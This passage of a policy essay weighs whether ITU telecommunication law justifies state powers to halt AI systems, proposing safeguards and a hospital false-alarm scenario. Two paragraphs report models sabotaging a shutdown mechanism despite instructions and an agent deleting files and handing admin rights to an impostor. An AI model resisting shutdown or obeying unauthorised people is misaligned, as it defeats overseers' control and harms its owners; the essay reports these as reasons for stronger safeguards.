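A former ITU official defended something close to the first premise on CircleID (2017). He described a continuous body of law since Dresden under which states may inspect and stop communication that harms national security. He was writing about cyber security, so the extension to AI is not his. Digital Watch's *Why ITU's legacy still shapes our digital world* connects the first telegraph agreements to ChatGPT, but a long institutional history doesn't show that the halting clauses cover a chatbot.

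The second premise holds for text sent between a doctor in Brazil and a data centre in Ireland, because the ITU's definition of telecommunication covers internet traffic. It does not hold for the calculation in the data centre, so the argument supports Brazil's right to stop the traffic but not a right to shut down the system in Ireland.

In Article 34, "private telecommunications" presumably refers to who sends them and not to confidentiality, since the annex to the ITU Constitution defines private telegrams as all telegrams except government and service ones. The article would then cover a commercial service open to millions of people. Government telecommunications are those sent by a short list of senders, including ministers, military commanders and diplomats, and the replies to them. A state therefore couldn't use Article 34 to cut off a minister's questions to a foreign model, or the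 model's answers. A public hospital is not on the list, so its traffic would not be exempt. This exemption matters little in practice, since Article 35 lets a state suspend all kinds of traffic.

Article 35 also covers outgoing traffic. In June 2026 the United States could in principle have ordered network operators to stop people abroad from reaching Anthropic's two models, and it would then have had to notify every other ITU member immediately. Instead, it sent its order to Anthropic. That order probably did not suspend a telecommunication service and so did not trigger the duty to notify. A government can thus achieve much the same effect abroad by ordering a company to withdraw a model, and it takes on fewer obligations.

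#### Human rights and trade

A block on an AI service also has to meet the human-rights tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. A UN special rapporteur quoted by CCDCOE concluded that network shutdowns "invariably fail to meet the standard of necessity". Blocking one service is easier to justify because the rest of the internet stays available, but it would be hard to justify if the government's real objection was to the model's answers about the government.

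Trade law also limits shutdown powers. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a member's freedom to block a foreign service depends first on whether it promised to open that sector. Many members made their promises in the 1990s, using terms such as "data processing services", which may or may not cover chatbots. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, a country had banned a service it had promised to admit, and the WTO's Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero.

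A government can still rely on the exceptions for public order, public morals and security in the WTO's services agreement. But in 2019 a WTO panel, ruling on the matching security exception for goods, held that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. The services agreement also generally requires members to give foreign suppliers prompt review of administrative decisions. An AI company may therefore have a right to review that ITU law does not give telecommunications users.

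Governments already block foreign AI services without relying on the ITU. Perez notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI direct the internet regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against services from outside the mainland. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The authority published its conditions in April, and the service returned on the 28th.

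The argument from existing law is therefore sound but adds little to what governments can already do. Its main practical value is that a government relying on Article 35 must notify other states.

### From the line to the machine

The next argument is that states should have a power to halt AI systems themselves, by analogy with the power they have kept since 1850 to halt dangerous telecommunications traffic. The international network grew despite that power, and AI systems also cross borders and can endanger states. This argument is also a reconstruction, since the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act argue from recent incidents and Perez argues from escalators, chemical plants and railways. The analogy depends on how closely AI resembles a telegraph line in five respects.

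A telegram does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas an AI agent can delete a hospital's records itself. The case for halting an agent is therefore stronger than the case for stopping a message, even though halting the agent doesn't undo what it has already done.

Perez also distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account sends the email. Officials can often stop the harm by revoking that program's passwords, which leaves the model available to everyone else. Revoking one program's access is therefore the nearest equivalent to stopping a telegram, while withdrawing a model is closer to suspending a whole service.

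If Prussia closed its telegraph lines, a merchant in Paris could perhaps still reach St Petersburg through another country. But if the only company that runs an AI model withdraws it, nobody can use it. A telegraph office that is notified of a closure can reroute its traffic, whereas notice is of little use to a hospital that has no other system ready. A government that halts an AI model should therefore owe other states more than the ITU requires.

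Most of the governments that signed the 1865 convention ran their own telegraph networks, so they could halt a telegram by instructing their clerks. To halt an AI model, a government usually has to compel a company, which can refuse, sue or complain in public. The company's ability to resist is inconvenient in an emergency but gives some protection against abuse.

Relying on companies to cooperate has its own risks. The Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, and containing it took antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers. According to Perez, one participant recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because they would have quit. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the telephone, warning against waiting until "private power hardens into digital infrastructure".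 Private ownership is thus a reason to put a shutdown power in a statute, with a right to challenge its use, rather than to do without the power.

A sender can resend a stopped telegram, and a company can restart a halted model if it has kept the file. But a dangerous AI system might kill people while a government waits for proof, so waiting can be worse than halting a system by mistake.

Halts can do lasting damage too. Perez recounts that after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Alexander and Simon compare a reversible off-switch to quarantine and pre-trial detention, and would subject its use to regular safety reviews. These reviews would also protect the people who depend on a halted system.

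An AI system might resist being shut down, which a telecommunications cable cannot do. Perez cites an experiment with thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. They did so even when researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and the experimenters had deliberately made shutdown an obstacle to the task. In a benchmark built from ordinary situations, the rate was about 16%.

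Some agents instead obey people who have no authority over them. One shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A halting power therefore needs controls that the agent cannot alter, a way to authenticate the order, and a check that the system has stopped. Telecommunications law offers little guidance on any of these.

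#### Could the switch itself be dangerous?

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a compulsory switch would give attackers a target. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. CyberScoop compares the proposal with the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while preserving government access to them. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year.

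The Clipper flaw mainly let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access, which weakens the comparison. Perez gives a closer example. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was designed to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. This is a serious reason to secure an AI shutdown switch but a weaker reason not to require one, since companies that host models can already turn them off and attackers could already target those controls.

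Governments that lack a narrow power over AI systems may also use a much broader one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the whole internet to stop a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Article 35 would let each state suspend its own international service, but a global shutdown would harm hospitals, banks and emergency services everywhere. The analogy therefore supports some power over AI systems, mainly because suspending telecommunications is such a crude alternative, but it does not support copying Article 35.

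### The warning

The same history can also support an argument against a shutdown power. Telecommunication law gave governments a broad right to halt traffic, with weak notice requirements and no outside review, and governments used it to silence political opponents. They will probably use an AI shutdown power the same way if legislators draft it as broadly and with such weak checks.

The sources cover parts of this argument, but none makes the whole argument. Digital-rights groups and courts have documented the political shutdowns. Penney (2015) treats telegraph censorship, cable cutting and surveillance together as a case study in the control of global telecommunications. The closest source on AI is Rozenshtein's essay on the June directive. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the US government has enormous power over frontier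 AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the treaty led to the abuse. Egypt's ministers relied on domestic telecommunications law in 2011, and a government determined to break up protests might have cut the internet without any treaty. The ITU clauses probably made shutdowns a little easier to defend abroad but did not cause them. The wording of domestic law seems to matter more, as the quick rulings in Zimbabwe and Calcutta suggest.

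One case already makes it harder to assume that officials would use a security power over AI only for security. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law historically reserved for foreign adversaries. A federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. However, a procurement ban is not a shutdown, and there is no public evidence that the June directive was retaliation.

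#### Replies to the warning

Supporters of a broad power can reply that emergencies leave no time for judges. This is often true in the first hours, but it justifies a later review, not the absence of one. In March 2019 American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. They had a statute that let them act at once. (They were still slower than China and the European Union, which had grounded it one or two days earlier.)

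Officials also face limits on speed that no statute can remove. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need in deciding how to respond internationally, and an official who skips that step may halt the wrong system.

Another reply is that failing to halt something can lead to deaths, as it may have done when nobody jammed Radio Mille Collines in Rwanda. This is a strong argument for giving governments some power to halt, but a weaker one for leaving that power vague, because American officials were unsure whether they were allowed to act and a clear rule would have helped them more.

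A third reply is that shutting down an AI system does not always restrict speech. Halting an agent that is opening the valves at a waterworks censors nobody, but withdrawing a chatbot that people use to read about their government might be censorship. Because the same model can run both the agent and the chatbot, the law could let officials cut off an agent's access to tools on weaker evidence than they would need to withdraw a model from the public.

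### Which safeguards to copy

The safeguards in the table come mostly from cases where their absence did harm, or where a version of them helped.

| Safeguard | Experience behind it | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Egypt's law covered any situation related to national security | Nobody can list every danger in advance |
| Named decision-maker | Courts in Zimbabwe and West Bengal halted orders from officials who seemed to lack the power | The official may be unreachable, or an impostor may use his name |
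| Immediate notice abroad | Cameroon's shutdown disrupted the Central African Republic | Notice may alert an attacker |
| Time limit | Britain's telegraph warrants of 1863 lapsed after a week | A dangerous system does not become safe when the order expires |
| Later review | American cable companies never got a final ruling on the 1918 seizure | The damage is already done |
| Protected safety services | A hospital in Cairo could not phone the employee who had the key to its scanner | The hospital's copy may be the dangerous one |
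| Restoration rules | Anthropic's users had no date or published condition for the models' return | There is no agreed test of whether a model is safe |
| Compensation | The owner of the Manila cable recovered nothing | Officials may hesitate to halt a dangerous system |

The objection to time limits is serious but has an answer. Perez proposes that an emergency order should expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary. The order would also have to state its reasons, the conditions for resuming service and who may certify that those conditions are met. A system that is still dangerous would stay off, but officials would have to keep proving the danger. The conditions could be limited to the fault that prompted the order, so nobody would have to prove that the model is safe in general.

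A government can evade later court review by issuing a new order similar to the one a court blocked. In the drilling case, after a court blocked the six-month ban as too sweeping, the government replaced it with another to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the first ruling covered only the first ban. An AI statute could prevent such evasion by requiring the government to get a court's permission before issuing any new order based on the same evidence.

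Other governments need to know at once that a service has stopped and whom to call, but the explanation can wait if it might alert an attacker. Article 42 of the ITU Constitution lets members make special arrangements among themselves, so a group of states could promise one another fuller notice of network blocks without amending the Constitution. Notice of orders to AI companies would probably need a separate agreement.

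Exempting hospitals from every halt would be risky, because attackers or a rogue agent could exploit the exemption. Perez suggests instead requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going when AI fails, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. He finds no such requirement in existing law. Meeting it would be expensive, especially for poorer hospitals that adopted AI because they lacked staff, so governments that impose it should probably help to pay.

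The state could compensate users who had no part in the danger and recover the money from the developer if it was at fault, so compensation need not reward a careless developer. Officials might still hesitate to order a shutdown, but they would be under less pressure if the money came from a central fund rather than their own department's budget.

### A false alarm at the hospitals

Suppose a company in state A runs a model that hospitals in A, B and C use to sort emergency patients and check prescriptions. An automatic monitor reports that the model is copying patient records to an unknown server. A minister in A fears an attack and orders the company to shut the model down everywhere. In fact, the server is a new backup site that a hospital in B forgot to register.

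If A's law resembles Article 35, the minister does not need to give a reason or set an end date. A has to notify the governments of B and C, but nobody has to tell the hospitals, which find out when the model stops responding. One hospital in C has reduced its night staff because the model does much of the sorting. A patient there with a severe infection waits four hours and dies. The company finds the mistake by noon, but the minister has no deadline for lifting the order, and he takes three more days to admit the error.

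Even with the safeguards, officials might still have responded to the alarm by ordering a halt. The theft of patient records from several hospitals would meet most narrow triggers, and at 2 a.m. the evidence looked real. But a rule that the halt must be no wider than the danger would have pointed them to a smaller step, such as blocking the model's file transfers while leaving patient sorting running.

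Suppose the official on duty decides that only a full shutdown is safe. The company checks that the order is genuine, and A calls the emergency contacts in B and C at 2.15 a.m. The hospitals switch to their minimum service, and the one in C calls in two nurses. B's contact asks for the server's address and passes it to the hospitals, and by 4 a.m. one of them has recognised the address as its own backup site. Notifying other countries is useful here because the evidence that clears the model is in one of them.

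Under the order, service can resume only once the company proves that the transfers were authorised. The company does so, and the model is running again by early morning. A court later reviews the order and may well find that the official acted reasonably, even though she was wrong. The court could still establish why the monitor had no up-to-date list of backup sites.

Some patients might be harmed even in this version, and those outside A would find it hard to claim compensation under international law. The closest published analysis is CCDCOE's scenario of a shutdown that disrupts hospitals in a neighbouring state. A state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to, so A's good faith would not be a complete defence. But A has only stopped its own company from providing a service, and that is harder to call an interference with C than cutting C's internet connection would be.

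C could also argue that A is liable for harm across the border even if A did nothing unlawful. That idea comes mainly from pollution cases such as the *Trail Smelter* arbitration of 1941, over fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States. CCDCOE describes applying it to cyber operations as highly contested. The patient's family in C would therefore depend on A's statute, and a compensation clause would help them only if it covered people outside A.
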